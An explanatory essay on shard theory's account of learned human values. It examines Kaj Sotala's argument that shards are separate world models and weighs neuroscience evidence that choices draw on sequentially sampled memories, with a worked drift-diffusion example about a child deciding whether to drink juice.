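# Shard theory: are learned values small, separate world models?

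## Shard theory and where the question came from

Shard theory is an account of how people acquire their values. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, set it out in the September 2022 post *The shard theory of human values*. They describe a person's values as learned influences on decisions, which they call shards. Past rewards built up these shards, and each becomes active only in certain circumstances.

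CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice of the post, gives friendship as an example. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry responds. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. After enough repetitions, the person has a lasting inclination towards the friend's company, which becomes active when the friend is around or comes to mind.

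The post is part of *Shard Theory* (2022), a sequence of essays on the forum LessWrong by Pope, Turner and colleagues. Companion pieces argue that the genome cannot hold most human values and that a trained agent need not aim at reward. Another introduction with the same main title, which came out of the SERI MATS training programme, describes shard theory as a research programme on how an agent's history of reinforcement relates to the values it learns. That description covers artificial agents as well as people, although the 2022 post is about people.

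Pope and Turner say in the post that shards do not have world models of their own. Kaj Sotala replied in the comments that, in a sense, shards are only world models. Their disagreement is hard to understand without some idea of how the theory works.

### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner first assume that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, starts out locally random. Genes may fix which regions connect to which, but the fine wiring within a region begins more or less random and gets its structure from experience.

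If this is right, the concept of death does not form at a predictable place in a human brain. The concept of a tree is hard to find in a trained artificial neural network for the same reason. To make people afraid of death directly, the genome would have to contain wiring instructions for a concept whose location could not be known in advance. Pope and Turner infer that it contains no such instructions, and that a great many values and biases must therefore be learned.

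One reader objected that twin studies and genetic predictors show human biases to be partly heritable, and gave political attitudes as an example. An author replied that mathematical ability also seems to be heritable, though our ancestors faced little pressure to be good at mathematics and the genome probably does not hard-code it. Genes could improve the learning settings of certain brain regions, or alter how neurons first connect, without encoding any mathematics. This reply seems fair, but it leaves the post with a weaker claim than a quick reader might assume, because it allows genes to influence what a person ends up valuing as long as they do so by shaping the system that learns.

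The next assumption is that the brain does self-supervised learning. It constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, compares the prediction with what happens, and adjusts itself to predict better. It doesn't need a teacher, because it can check each prediction against what happens next. The predictions range from small ones, such as whether a cell in the visual cortex is about to detect an edge, to large ones, such as whether you are about to recognise a friend in the crowd. This learning produces a world model, which is learned machinery that predicts what will happen, including what will follow from an action.

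Finally, Pope and Turner assume that the brain does reinforcement learning. Here they do allow for hard-coded circuits, in the brainstem and midbrain, which produce reward under certain conditions. When reward arrives, the brain strengthens the computations that led to it, so that they are more likely to run again in similar circumstances. Penalties weaken computations in the same way. Each reward or penalty is a reinforcement event, and credit assignment is the process of determining which computations led to it. Pope and Turner suspect that the inborn version of credit assignment is rather crude and that people learn a better one.

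Shard theory involves two learning signals. Prediction error builds the world model, and reward builds the values.

Another reader asked what would falsify the theory, and the authors' side suggested testing its assumptions. If the brain did no reinforcement learning, the reasoning would fail, and if inborn, specialised modules explained most of the human mind, shards would explain little about human values. Direct experiments on shards are harder to design, because a person's current shards depend sensitively on that person's history of reward. Testing the assumptions is reasonable, but it could undermine the theory more easily than support it. Plenty of people who have never heard of shards believe that the brain predicts and that it learns from reward, so evidence for those beliefs does little to favour shard theory over its rivals. A later reviewer on the forum made the related complaint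 that most of the theory's claims were true or nearly so, but hardly any of the true ones were new, since writers on predictive processing and on multi-agent models of mind had already made them.

### How a baby comes to want juice

Pope and Turner use a story about a baby and a pouch of apple juice to show how a value could grow from these beginnings. They warn that the details are speculative and that they leave out hedges for brevity.

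Suppose the genome specifies a circuit that takes in the state of the taste buds and the body's need for food, and produces reward when a hungry baby has sugar on her tongue. The baby happens to pick up a juice pouch and sip from it. The circuit fires, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that just moved her arm and mouth. The next time a pouch is in front of her, she is more likely to grab it.

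At this stage she has only a reflex to move her arm towards a juice pouch when one is in the middle of her visual field. She cannot represent juice that she cannot see, so she behaves the same whether or not there is a pouch behind her. She also cannot learn a multi-step plan, because the early steps would have to depend on something she cannot currently sense.

Meanwhile she has been getting better at predicting, and she acquires a rudimentary world model that can represent the pouch as still there when it is out of sight. Then one day, when the juice is behind her and her world model represents it there, she happens to turn round. She sees the pouch, the old reflex fires, she drinks, and reward follows. Credit assignment now strengthens the turn as well as the grab, and it ties the turn to the circumstances in which it occurred. After many repetitions, the thought that the juice is behind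 her is enough to make her turn.

The baby in this story already knew where the juice was, through learning driven by prediction. Reward added a tendency to act on that knowledge. If the sugar circuit had never fired, she could still have known that there was a pouch behind her, but she would not have turned round for it.

On this account, planning comes next. In learning to predict what she will see and feel, the baby has also learned to predict what her own movements bring about. Reward then needs to strengthen only a small additional computation, which makes a movement if it is predicted to bring a juice pouch into view. This is a crude sort of planning, and the part that is harder to learn, the prediction, was in place before any reward for juice affected it.

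By now other rewards have shaped the baby too. She likes juice, but she also likes the friendly adult on the other side of the room. If she kept turning back and forth between them, she would get neither, so reinforcement should weed out this dithering. When several shards are active, something has to settle on one coherent plan. Pope and Turner find it useful to think of this as bidding. When the juice-shard is active, it fires in a way that has in the past made plans leading to juice more likely to go ahead. They describe this as a bid for plans that involve drinking juice, and perhaps also as a bid against plans that do not. The world model determines which plans involve drinking juice.

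Pope and Turner think the bid is for juice itself, not for juice as a means to reward (the firing of the baby's sugar circuit). In their account, the computations that reward strengthened were mostly about the pouch (where it was, how to reach it, what to do with it), so they steer her towards plans that she expects to end with juice in her mouth.

One commenter pointed out a close parallel to this bidding in the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Separate regions of its pallium, the structure from which the mammalian cortex evolved, control separate behaviours such as tracking prey or fleeing from a predator. Each region sends a signal to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that keeps all the behaviours suppressed and releases the one with the strongest signal. The commenter took this as independent support for shard theory, and it does give some support to the general idea of competing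 bids. The parallel is weaker for world models. Each region of the lamprey's pallium gathers the information that sets the strength of its own signal, whereas the juice-shard in Pope and Turner's story relies on predictions from a world model that the baby built for general purposes.

### What Pope and Turner mean by a shard

Pope and Turner define a *value* as any contextual influence on decision-making. This broad definition covers the wish to see a friend and the urge to give money to a homeless person, but also the pull a hungry person feels when passing a doughnut, which most people would call a desire or a temptation. They concede that few people would list doughnuts among their values, and in such cases they prefer to speak of a doughnut shard.

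A *shard* consists of the contextually activated computations that are downstream of similar past reinforcement events. The juice-shard therefore includes the early reflex, the habit of turning round and the later planning. These belong to one shard because the sugar reward from drinking juice strengthened all of them. The definition doesn't specify how similar two reinforcement events have to be for their effects to count as one shard. A *subshard* is a contextually activated component of a shard, such as "if a juice pouch is in front of me, grab it".

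In these definitions, "context" means the inputs that reach a circuit in the brain and affect whether it fires. These inputs, which Pope and Turner call the *mental context*, may come from other parts of the brain as well as from the senses. If two babies are looking at the same bare wall but only one remembers a pouch of juice behind her, their mental contexts differ, and only that baby turns round.

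The world model can thus affect a shard in two ways. It can supply part of the mental context that activates the shard, as when the baby represents the juice as being behind her. It can also predict where a plan would lead, which affects how strongly the shard supports that plan. Pope and Turner say that a sophisticated shard "queries" the world model, which implies that the model is outside the shard.

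Pope and Turner say that shards are not discrete subagents with their own world models and mental workspaces, though the language of bidding and querying may suggest otherwise. In a subagent model, a mind is a collection of smaller agents, each trying to achieve its own goal as fully as it can. Shards, they say, vary a great deal. Some are bare reflexes, while others use the world model to steer towards a particular future. Some become active only when a hungry person sees a lollipop, and others do so whenever a certain person comes to mind. Pope and Turner think most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one.

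The juice story fits the remark about world models, since the baby has one growing world model and every subshard that needs a prediction gets it from there. But Pope and Turner build the single world model into the story's setup. Their three assumptions cover which learning signal trains the predictive machinery, not how many separate pieces that machinery has. Prediction error could in principle train many small models, some used by only one shard, and all three assumptions would still hold. The remark therefore needs separate support, which people started to ask for in the comments.

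### The exchange in the comments

The reader who raised the question was friendly to the theory. Shards seemed to this reader to extend classical conditioning, the kind of learning Pavlov found in his dogs, from the short term to much longer-term plans. But the claim that shards are not full subagents puzzled the reader. Different shards would presumably share parts of a world model, and to that extent would not be fully distinct. The reader asked whether the authors meant only this, or whether they meant that even a very complicated shard with a long planning horizon, such as one for earning money on the stock market, does not count as an agent.

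Turner replied that he guessed even the most advanced shards would not have private world models that they can "query in relative isolation" from all the others. He had mainly wanted to keep readers from thinking that he and Pope were positing a lot of homunculi, and he wondered whether he should just have said that. He added that he knew relatively little about how more advanced shards behave. He could tell interesting stories about them, but he lacked the evidence to know whether they were true.

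This is much more tentative than the post, and it changes the claim slightly. The post says that shards don't have "their own" world models, which could mean several things, and the reader had asked about shared parts. Turner's answer is about isolation. It treats a world model as private if one shard can consult it while the others have little effect on what it returns. By this definition, two shards could store their knowledge in different places and still lack private world models, if neither could use its knowledge without involving the rest of the mind. They could also share most of their machinery but use it so separately that the sharing hardly mattered. Turner did not say whether the stock-market shard is an agent, which was the other half of the reader's question.

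Kaj Sotala, who had for some years been writing about minds as collections of interacting parts, replied to Turner's guess by asking how it fit with therapeutic techniques such as Internal Family Systems. In these techniques, people attend to different "parts" of themselves and seem to find that the parts don't share all of their beliefs about the world. Sotala then introduced a hypothesis by the neuroscientists Michael Shadlen and Daphna Shohamy about how memories feed into a choice, copying his summary of it from his 2019 post *Subagents, neural Turing machines, thought selection, and blindspots*. He suspected the hypothesis was roughly right, and his conclusion about shards depends on it.

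Sotala argued that if this is right, each physically separate memory network that suggests an action is good or bad is effectively its own shard, and shards effectively have separate world models. A memory network is a set of connected neurons that stores a memory or a group of related ones. Because each network is itself a miniature world model, shards would in a sense be nothing but separate world models.

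## The argument that shards are small world models

Sotala illustrated his conclusion with an example similar to Pope and Turner's baby. Suppose an adult hands a child some juice. The child remembers that licking the juice tasted sweet. She also remembers various times when adults taught her to say "thank you" when someone gave her something.

In Sotala's view, each of these is both a miniature world model and a shard. The juice memory models one small fact, that licking the juice lets you taste something sweet. The thank-you memory models the situations in which people expect you to say "thank you", and Sotala says it contains no model of what happens when you lick juice. The juice memory presumably contains nothing about thanking people, since he calls the two separate.

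The juice memory links an action to its result, whereas the thank-you memory links a situation to an action. As Sotala describes it, the thank-you memory need not include what happens to children who forget their manners. It also pools many lessons, while the juice memory could come from a single lick, so the term "memory network" has to cover both single memories and groups of them.

### The argument step by step

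Sotala packed the argument into one long sentence. It has four premises and two conclusions:

1. People choose by retrieving memories that bear on how good each option is.
2. Those memories lie in physically separate networks.
3. Each such network that suggests that an action is good or bad is a shard.
4. A memory network is a miniature world model.
5. So shards have separate world models.
6. So, in a sense, shards are nothing but separate world models.

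Premises 1 and 2 are empirical, so experiments can count for or against them. Sotala took them from *Decision Making and Sequential Sampling from Memory* (Shadlen and Shohamy, 2016), which suggests, for example, that someone choosing between two snacks recalls what it was like to eat them. In *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans*, experimenters reminded people of a single earlier trial and found that the reward from that trial affected their later choices. *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions* compares amnesic patients with healthy people on similar tasks. Shadlen and Shohamy call their hypotheses speculative, so all of Sotala's conclusions about shards are conditional on them.

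Premises 3 and 4 are mostly proposals about how to use the word "shard". You could know everything about a child's brain and still have to decide whether to call the juice memory a shard. Sotala identifies shards by a network's location and by whether it favours or disfavours an action. Pope and Turner had already defined a shard by the reinforcement events that built it.

These definitions can give different numbers of shards. Suppose the juice memory and the thank-you memory shared most of their neurons. Sotala's usage would then seem to give a single shard that favours both licking and thanking. Pope and Turner could still count two, because sugar built one and the approval of adults built the other. Perhaps the definitions pick out the same things in real brains, but Sotala doesn't argue that they do.

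The term "world model" is similarly ambiguous. If it means learned machinery that predicts what will happen, it is unclear whether a stored episode predicts anything. If it means anything that represents part of the world, premise 4 is nearly true by definition, and less follows from it.

It is fine to propose a new use for a word, but if Sotala means something different by "shard" than Pope and Turner do, the two sides may no longer disagree. He could be right that his shards have separate world models while Pope and Turner are right that theirs don't.

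### Whether the world models are separate

Step 5 is a claim about shards in general, and the premises don't quite support it. Premise 3 makes every network of a certain kind a shard, but it leaves open whether other things are shards too. So even if every premise is true, it follows only that some shards are world models.

The shards this leaves out are ordinary. In Pope and Turner's example, the baby's early grabbing reflex is already part of her juice-shard, though she can reach without recalling a sweet taste. Shadlen and Shohamy also allow for such cases, saying that many decisions rest on habits or on a single sample of evidence.

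Sotala could close this gap by treating premise 3 as a definition, so that only memory networks count as shards. But then the theory would no longer cover the early reflexes, or a fair amount of what the 2022 post was meant to explain. He could instead count a reflex's wiring as a kind of memory, though that makes it harder to believe that every memory is a world model.

A more serious problem is that premise 2 is about where memories are, while the conclusion is about what they model. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that networks in separate places also have separate contents. This doesn't follow from anything Sotala says about memory and choice. The juice network and the thank-you network could lie in different parts of the cortex and both store the fact that adults sometimes hand out juice, just as two phones can carry the same street map. Separate contents don't require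 separate places either, since one phone can carry maps of two cities.

Sotala does assert the missing premise for his own example when he says that the thank-you memory contains no model of the consequences of licking juice. But the child is imagined, so he can stipulate what her memories contain. A case in his 2019 post looks rather different. Someone is wondering whether to trust a friend in a risky venture. One part of the person's mind holds that allies are important and that trusting the friend would be a way to gain one. Another part holds that betrayal would be really bad and that the friend seems untrustworthy. Both parts seem to have some model of the friend and the venture. They emphasise and favour different things, but their contents plainly overlap.

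The missing premise could be weakened to say only that the contents differ somewhat. That is much easier to accept, because memories of different things obviously differ, but it is too weak to count against Pope and Turner's view. They can agree that the child's knowledge of juice and her knowledge of manners are in different places and have different contents, and still say that both belong to one world model, just as an atlas with France on one page and Japan on another is still one atlas.

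They would be two models if each could make its predictions without much help from the other or from the rest of what the child knows. Turner guessed that shards don't have this kind of independence. He can accept step 5 if it means only that different memories are stored in different places. If it means that each shard can use its own model in isolation, it contradicts his guess, and Sotala needs evidence about how the networks work together, which their locations alone don't provide.

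### What "nothing but" could mean

Even if every shard were a world model, there could be more to being a shard than being a world model.

The memory that Paris is the capital of France is a miniature world model by premise 4. But it doesn't favour any action on its own, so it doesn't meet premise 3's condition for being a shard. Sotala set that condition himself, counting a memory network as a shard only if it suggests that an action is good or bad. So a shard needs a feature that a world model can lack, which step 6 leaves out.

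Which action the Paris memory favours depends on something else about you. If a quiz asks for the capital of France, the memory helps you give the right answer if you want to win, or avoid it if you want to lose.

The juice memory has this problem too, though it is less obvious because most children like sweet things. Sotala describes it as the memory that licking the juice lets you taste something sweet. That description doesn't include sweetness being good. A child who had just eaten too much cake could have the same memory and push the juice away. Likewise, a child could know when adults expect a "thank you" and have no desire to say it.

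Shadlen and Shohamy's account of the process fits this worry. They hypothesise that recalling a memory *leads to* the assignment of value, which then provides evidence for the choice. They also suggest that remembering how many calories a snack contains might favour one option or another depending on how full the person is, even though the calorie count is the same either way.

Sotala's 2019 post gives another reason for doubt. Its model of the mind includes learned rules, some of which trigger movements, and items in working memory count as evidence for applying one rule or another. When a rule seems to have had good results, credit assignment probably strengthens the connections that made those items count as evidence for it. Reward thus changes how strongly an item, such as the memory of a sweet taste, pushes towards an action, while the item itself can stay the same. By Pope and Turner's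 definition, a connection strengthened this way is the sort of thing that belongs to a shard, but it isn't obviously a model of anything.

Step 6 could be rescued if the child's memory models how good the juice tasted as well as its sweetness. Favouring the juice would then be one more prediction. Brains may work this way, but that is a substantial claim, and Sotala's premises don't include it.

How much of this counts against him depends on what he meant by "nothing but". He could have meant that a shard and a small world model are the same object, but one object can have two roles. If you hold a door open with a brick, the doorstop is the brick, but knowing that it's a brick doesn't tell you that it's a doorstop. In the same way, the neurons that store the juice memory could also make up a shard, but that wouldn't explain why their activity leads the child to lick the juice. The Paris memory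 refutes the bolder claim that being a world model is the same thing as being a shard, but it doesn't refute the claim that a shard and a world model are the same object.

Alternatively, he could have meant that shards are made only of small world models. The juice-shard would be a collection of memories, such as how the juice tasted and where the pouch usually is. This reading fits Pope and Turner's remark that shards are just collections of subshards. But it requires every subshard to be a memory that models something, and the subshard "if a juice pouch is in front of me, grab it" doesn't seem to be such a memory.

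A much weaker reading is that shards and world models overlap. The juice-shard would include the memory of sweetness, but also the grabbing reflex and whatever makes sweetness attractive to the child. This reading is easy to believe, but "nothing but" would be an odd way to express it.

Sotala's hedges suggest different readings. He says that each network is "effectively" its own shard and that shards "effectively" have separate world models. This sounds like a loose identity claim, in which the network does a shard's job whether or not it meets the definition of one. He also says "there's a sense in which" shards are nothing but world models, but he doesn't say whether he means that shards are identical to world models or composed of them.

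His most revealing hedge is a parenthesis about the juice example, where he says the memory of sweetness is a shard, or at least "an important component of a shard". The memory may therefore be only part of a shard, perhaps what Pope and Turner call a subshard. If all the other components are also memories of this kind, a shard could still be made up of small world models, but if some aren't, the two only overlap. He adds no such qualification to his claims that a memory network is a miniature world model and that the juice model and the thank-you model are separate.

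Given how Sotala qualified the claim that shards and world models are the same thing, the strongest version he can fairly be held to is conditional. If Shadlen and Shohamy are roughly right, a memory network that counts for or against an action is at least an important component of a shard, it models a small part of the world, and its model is separate from those in other shards. This claim covers only shards that work through memories, and it still depends on the missing premise about content. But it conflicts with the 2022 post, which puts the world model outside the shard, because on this view some of the child's knowledge about juice is part of the juice-shard.

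## How memories could feed a choice, and whether they lie apart in the brain

Sotala's two premises about the brain are that choices draw on memories and that those memories lie in separate networks. He took both from Shadlen and Shohamy, who were mainly trying to explain why choosing takes time. The first premise is their central claim. They say much less about where memories lie, and most of the relevant evidence comes from experiments on mice.

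### Adding up evidence

People choose more slowly and less consistently between two snacks when they like them about equally. Judgements about what people see follow the same pattern, and the explanation for those judgements is fairly well established.

In the standard experiment, a person or a monkey watches a cloud of flickering dots. Some drift left or right together while the rest move at random, and the viewer has to judge the overall direction. Certain neurons in the visual cortex fire faster the more strongly the dots move to the right, and others do the same for the left. At any moment, the difference between the two groups is a noisy sample of evidence about the direction. Neurons elsewhere add up these samples, a process called evidence accumulation, and the viewer decides when the total reaches a threshold for left or right. If few of the dots drift together, the samples are weak,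 so the total takes longer to reach a threshold and is more likely to reach the wrong one.

When monkeys answer with an eye movement, experimenters can track the total as it grows by recording the firing rates of some neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the cortex that helps to plan eye movements.

A picture of two snacks is different because everything in it is visible from the start. Someone who already knows which snack she prefers has no obvious reason to accumulate evidence. Yet the same models fit people's choices between snacks and how long they take to choose. Shadlen and Shohamy propose that the samples of evidence come from memory.

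They use another experiment to link decisions about dots to choices between snacks. Kira, Yang and Shadlen (2015), in *A Neural Implementation of Wald’s Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, trained two monkeys to choose between two targets, only one of which would bring a reward. Shapes appeared one at a time, every 250 milliseconds, until the monkey chose a target by looking at it. Four of the eight shapes appeared more often when the reward was at one target, and the other four when it was at the other target. Some shapes were more reliable guides than others.

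The right weight for a shape is its log likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more likely the shape is if the reward is at one target than if it is at the other. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their weights add. Suppose the first shape is three times as likely if the reward is at the left target, and the second is twice as likely if it is at the right. If the odds started even, they are now 3 to 2 in favour of the left, and the weights add up to log 3 − log 2, which is log(3/2).

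The monkeys did something close to this sum. A monkey that used only one shape per trial could have been right at most 63% of the time, but these two were right 85% and 80% of the time and relied on an average of 5.7 and 2.4 shapes. The total evidence at the moment of choice was about the same whether a monkey had used many shapes or few, as you would expect if it stopped at a threshold. Kira and colleagues also recorded 67 LIP neurons, whose firing rates rose and fell with the running total and reached a similar level each time before the monkey chose.

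The monkey has to have learned what pentagons are worth, since nothing about their look favours the left target, and it has to use what it learned each time one appears. Shadlen and Shohamy count each use as a retrieval from memory that changes the running total. They think something similar happens when a person chooses between snacks, except that the person retrieves richer memories and also imagines eating the snack in the near future. So in their view, the person's evidence comes in a sequence, like the monkey's shapes, even though the snacks aren't shown one after another.

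### A worked choice about the juice

Suppose, in a simple version of the model, that Sotala's child can either drink the juice at once or hold off, perhaps to say "thank you" first. Her running total starts at zero. Evidence for drinking at once raises it, and evidence for holding off lowers it. She drinks at once if the total reaches +*A* and holds off if it reaches −*A*. The drift, *m*, is the total's average change per unit of time. Random noise with a variance of 1 per unit of time makes the total vary around this trend.

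The chance that she drinks at once is then

1 / (1 + exp(−2*mA*))

and the mean time until she decides is

(*A* / *m*) × tanh(*mA*)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is a function that is close to *x* when *x* is small and levels off at 1 when *x* is large.

The second formula follows from the first. The total always ends at +*A* or −*A*, so its average final value is *A* times the chance of drinking at once minus *A* times the chance of holding off, which equals *A* × tanh(*mA*). The total climbs at an average rate of *m*, so dividing its average final value by *m* gives the average time taken. For a given threshold, close calls take the longest on average, with a maximum mean time of *A*² when *m* is zero and both choices are equally likely.

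Suppose *A* is 1 and the memory that the juice tasted sweet supplies evidence with a drift of 0.8. The thank-you memory counts against drinking right away, so its drift is −0.3. These numbers are invented, and the 0.8 already assumes that the child likes sweet things.

| What supplies the evidence | Drift | Chance of drinking at once | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness memory alone | 0.8 | 83% | 0.83 |
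| Thank-you memory alone | −0.3 | 35% | 0.97 |
| Both, in fast and equal alternation | 0.25 | 62% | 0.98 |

When the two memories alternate fast enough, the total behaves as if it had one source with their average drift, (0.8 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.25. The thank-you memory makes the child less likely to drink at once and slows her down, because the evidence is more evenly balanced. A higher threshold would make her more careful. With *A* at 2, she would follow the larger drift more often, with a 73% chance of drinking at once, but the choice would take 3.7 units of time on average.

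This example fits Sotala's description rather well, since two memories push in opposite directions and the outcome depends on both. But a single memory with a drift of 0.25 would produce the same choices and decision times. So although accumulation models fit people's choices, we can infer almost nothing from that fit about how many memory networks supplied the evidence.

Slow alternation would be easier to detect, because the order of the memories would then affect the choice. If the child usually decided before the thank-you memory came up, her chance of drinking at once would be close to 83%. If that memory usually came up first and determined her choice, the chance would be close to 35%. Shadlen and Shohamy expect the order in which people probe their memories to affect what they choose.

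### Why the memories would take turns

It isn't obvious why memories should be used one at a time, since a single retrieval may take only about a tenth of a second and several could presumably happen at once. Shadlen and Shohamy propose that the delay comes after retrieval, when the memories have to change the running total.

Many parts of the brain could supply evidence for a choice, but Shadlen and Shohamy doubt that all of them connect directly to the neurons that hold the total. They suggest that the sources share a small number of narrow channels, which they call "pipes". One of these might run from the striatum to the cortex through the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. In the symbols task, any of eight shapes could appear at any of four places, and each had to be able to raise or lower the firing of the same LIP neurons. Shadlen and Shohamy find it hard to imagine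 how so many different instructions could reach those neurons at once, so they conclude that the evidence has to arrive from one source at a time.

If they are right, the pipe affects how long the child takes to decide much more than what she decides. Without the pipe, both of her memories could add evidence at the same time. If their noise were independent, the drift and the variance would both be double what they are when the memories alternate. She would still drink at once 62% of the time, but would decide in 0.49 units of time instead of 0.98.

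Sotala's summary of the hypothesis gets most of this right, including the limited number of pipes and the turn-taking. But he places the different pieces of information in "physically disparate memory networks and neuronal sites", and the phrase "physically disparate memory networks" does not appear in Shadlen and Shohamy's paper. Their closest phrase is "all possible sites—perceptual or mnemonic", which implies that memories are in more than one place, but not that each memory has its own network. Sotala needs each memory to have its own network if he is to count each network as a shard.

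One of their own suggestions even counts against the memories being stored apart. They think that for simple, well-practised associations, such as what each of the eight shapes is worth, the striatum may be where the sight of a shape turns into an instruction to change the total. In that case, one structure could hold the monkey's knowledge of all eight shapes, and the shapes would still have to take turns at the pipe. Taking turns is therefore evidence that there is only one pipe, not that the memories are stored separately.

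The anatomy is also the most speculative part of the paper. Shadlen and Shohamy call the pipe a metaphor and the labels and arrows in their diagram hypothetical. They exempt habits and one-sample decisions from their account, and they also allow that the brain sometimes acquires several samples in parallel and combines them quickly. For example, some areas of the cortex receive signals about balance and vision together, and might not need to process them one at a time.

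The idea of a bottleneck has since gained some support. Kang, Löffler and colleagues (2021), in *Multiple decisions about one object involve parallel sensory acquisition*, asked people to judge both the colour and the motion of a single cloud of dots. Making one judgement harder did not make the other less accurate. People took in the colour and the motion in parallel, but their response times showed that the two decisions did not form simultaneously. A bottleneck would cause this kind of delay. However, the study tested two decisions about something in view, while the child is making one decision from memory.

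A 2025 experiment, *The relationship between confidence and gaze-at-nothing oculomotor dynamics during decision-making*, comes closer to her situation. During intervals when people could not see the options they were choosing between, their eyes moved in much the same way as when the options were on the screen. This suggests that they were evaluating the options more or less one after the other in working memory. According to the paper, though, only neural recordings can show the timing of these evaluations. Eye movements also can't show whether the two options draw on different memory networks, since a person could look back and forth between two things she remembers with the same cells.

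### Whether people really sample their memories

By 2016 there was some evidence that people can choose this way. Shadlen and Shohamy describe an experiment in which people learned which snack went with which place on a screen and then chose between the places, which required remembering the snacks. Their choices and response times fitted an accumulation model. But the experiment didn't show whether people do anything similar when the snacks are familiar and right in front of them. Shadlen and Shohamy predicted that they do, and that people with amnesia would therefore be abnormally slow or erratic even at choices that don't seem to require memory.

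*The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, a 2019 paper by Shadlen, Shohamy and several colleagues, tested this. People need the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, to remember particular events. In the first experiment, 30 healthy people lay in a scanner and chose between pairs of foods they had already rated. For comparison, they judged whether a cloud of dots was more blue or more yellow. The longer someone took over a food choice, the more active the hippocampus was, and the relation was stronger for foods than for colours. This relation appeared in parts of the hippocampus that also responded when the same people recognised objects they had seen two days earlier.

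Brain scans can show that activity accompanies deliberation, but not that deliberation depends on it, so the second experiment compared six amnesic patients with 14 healthy people of similar age, education and verbal ability. The patients judged the colours about as quickly and accurately as the healthy people, but they took almost twice as long to choose between foods, and their choices agreed less well with their own earlier ratings. This is probably the best evidence for Sotala's first premise, though six patients is not many, and the damage extended to the tissue around the hippocampus. The patients' choices also still followed their ratings to a considerable extent, so they hadn't lost their only source of information about how much they liked the foods.

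Other studies of hippocampal damage are consistent with this. In *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions* (2017), patients made intransitive choices, such as preferring A to B and B to C, but C to A. The paper suggests that memories in the hippocampus may be inputs to a calculation of value elsewhere. In *Hippocampal damage disrupts the latent decision-making processes underlying approach-avoidance conflict processing* (2025), people learned which images won points in a game and which lost them. Those with hippocampal damage learned this about as well as the others, but when a winning image appeared together with a losing one, they went for the pair more often. According to a fitted accumulation model, this was partly because they were slower to gather evidence for avoiding the pair.

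This last result is also relevant to the child, because her memories conflict in a similar way. It suggests that someone can know that one thing is good and another is bad, and still have trouble using both pieces of knowledge in a single choice.

Recordings from single neurons show the process more closely. *Sequential sampling from memory underlies action selection during abstract decision-making*, an undated draft by Shushruth and Shadlen, describes two monkeys that watched moving dots and then reported the direction by looking at a target of the correct colour. The targets appeared only after the dots had gone, in places that the monkey couldn't predict. One monkey took roughly 150 to 175 milliseconds longer to respond after the weakest motion than after the strongest, although the colours were equally easy to tell apart. If it had already decided while watching the dots, it would only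 have had to find the correct colour, so the delay suggests that it was still deciding after the targets appeared.

The other monkey responded quickly and did rather badly until the experimenters made it wait after the targets appeared. It then did as well with about 11% of the dots moving together as it had with 20%, even though it received no new information about the dots while it waited. Recordings from 60 neurons in LIP fit this behaviour. Their activity depended little or not at all on the motion while the dots were visible, and began to reflect it once the targets appeared. So both monkeys seem to have been accumulating evidence from memory. But they were remembering dots that had only just vanished, which is very different from a child remembering being taught manners.

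#### Doubts about the adding up

Even if people do consult their memories, they may not add up what they find. The 2019 paper on the hippocampus expresses noticeably more doubt that they do than Shadlen and Shohamy did in 2016. It says that it is hard to imagine the brain summing evidence about quite different features of a food, although the brain might convert them into a common currency. According to the paper, it is at least as likely that each sample produces a new estimate of what the person prefers, and that the person stops as soon as one estimate is compelling enough. Accumulation models can fit such a process so well that the paper's data don't distinguish the two possibilities.

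If this alternative is right, the formulas for the juice describe the child's behaviour but not what goes on in her head. Sweetness and politeness are very different considerations, and perhaps she never combines them but just acts on the first memory that makes the choice clear enough. This would hardly weaken Sotala's argument, because its premise doesn't require her to add the considerations together.

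He has more reason to worry about whether the memories lead to the same answer each time. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the choices of 30 people, apparently the same 30 who had been in the scanner. They had first said how much they would pay, from $0 to $3, for each of 60 snacks. They then chose between pairs of snacks 210 times, and picked the one they had priced higher only 64% of the time. Zylberberg and colleagues suspected that the values themselves were changing, rather than that retrieval was noisy, which is the usual explanation.

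They tried a simple rule that, after each choice, raises the value of the chosen snack and lowers the value of the rejected one by the same amount. A change of about $0.18 worked best on average, and the updated values predicted both choices and response times better than the original prices did. The rule worked less well when applied to the same choices in reverse order. If the prices had merely been inaccurate reports of values that never changed, it should have worked equally well in either order. The same difference appeared in another group's data but not in a third group's.

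Zylberberg and colleagues explain the changes by a person's state of mind, which can outlast a single choice. The sight of French fries may make you notice that you want something salty, and saltiness then counts for more in the next few choices. If so, a memory's contribution to a choice depends on the person's state of mind at the time, and a memory network that favours an action today may not favour it tomorrow. But their data support this interpretation only indirectly. In the model they fitted, successive samples about a snack resemble one another, but each snack's value drifts separately from the others, whereas a craving for salt would presumably change the values of many snacks together.

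*Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies* (2026) tried to make the samples observable by having people repeatedly produce possible outcomes of two gambles before choosing between them. The outcomes were a biased selection and depended on the ones people had produced earlier. This is more evidence that successive samples are not independent, at least when people have to put them into words.

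A simulation gives another reason for caution about all such experiments. The standard alternative to sampling is that people blend their past rewards into a running estimate of each option's value and forget the individual episodes. Ramírez-Ruiz and Ebitz (2025), in *Noisy Memory Generates Value in Changing Environments*, built simple artificial agents that never calculate values, but remember individual rewards imperfectly and choose by sampling those memories. On several classic tasks, the agents still behaved much as if they were calculating values. Behaviour alone is therefore a poor guide to which method an animal uses, so the evidence from patients and neural recordings deserves more weight than the fitted models.

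People probably draw on memory in at least some choices between familiar things, particularly difficult choices. Sotala's first premise is therefore reasonably well supported, provided that he doesn't extend it to every choice. None of these experiments tests his second premise, because none compares where two memories are in the brain.

### Whether two memories have separate places

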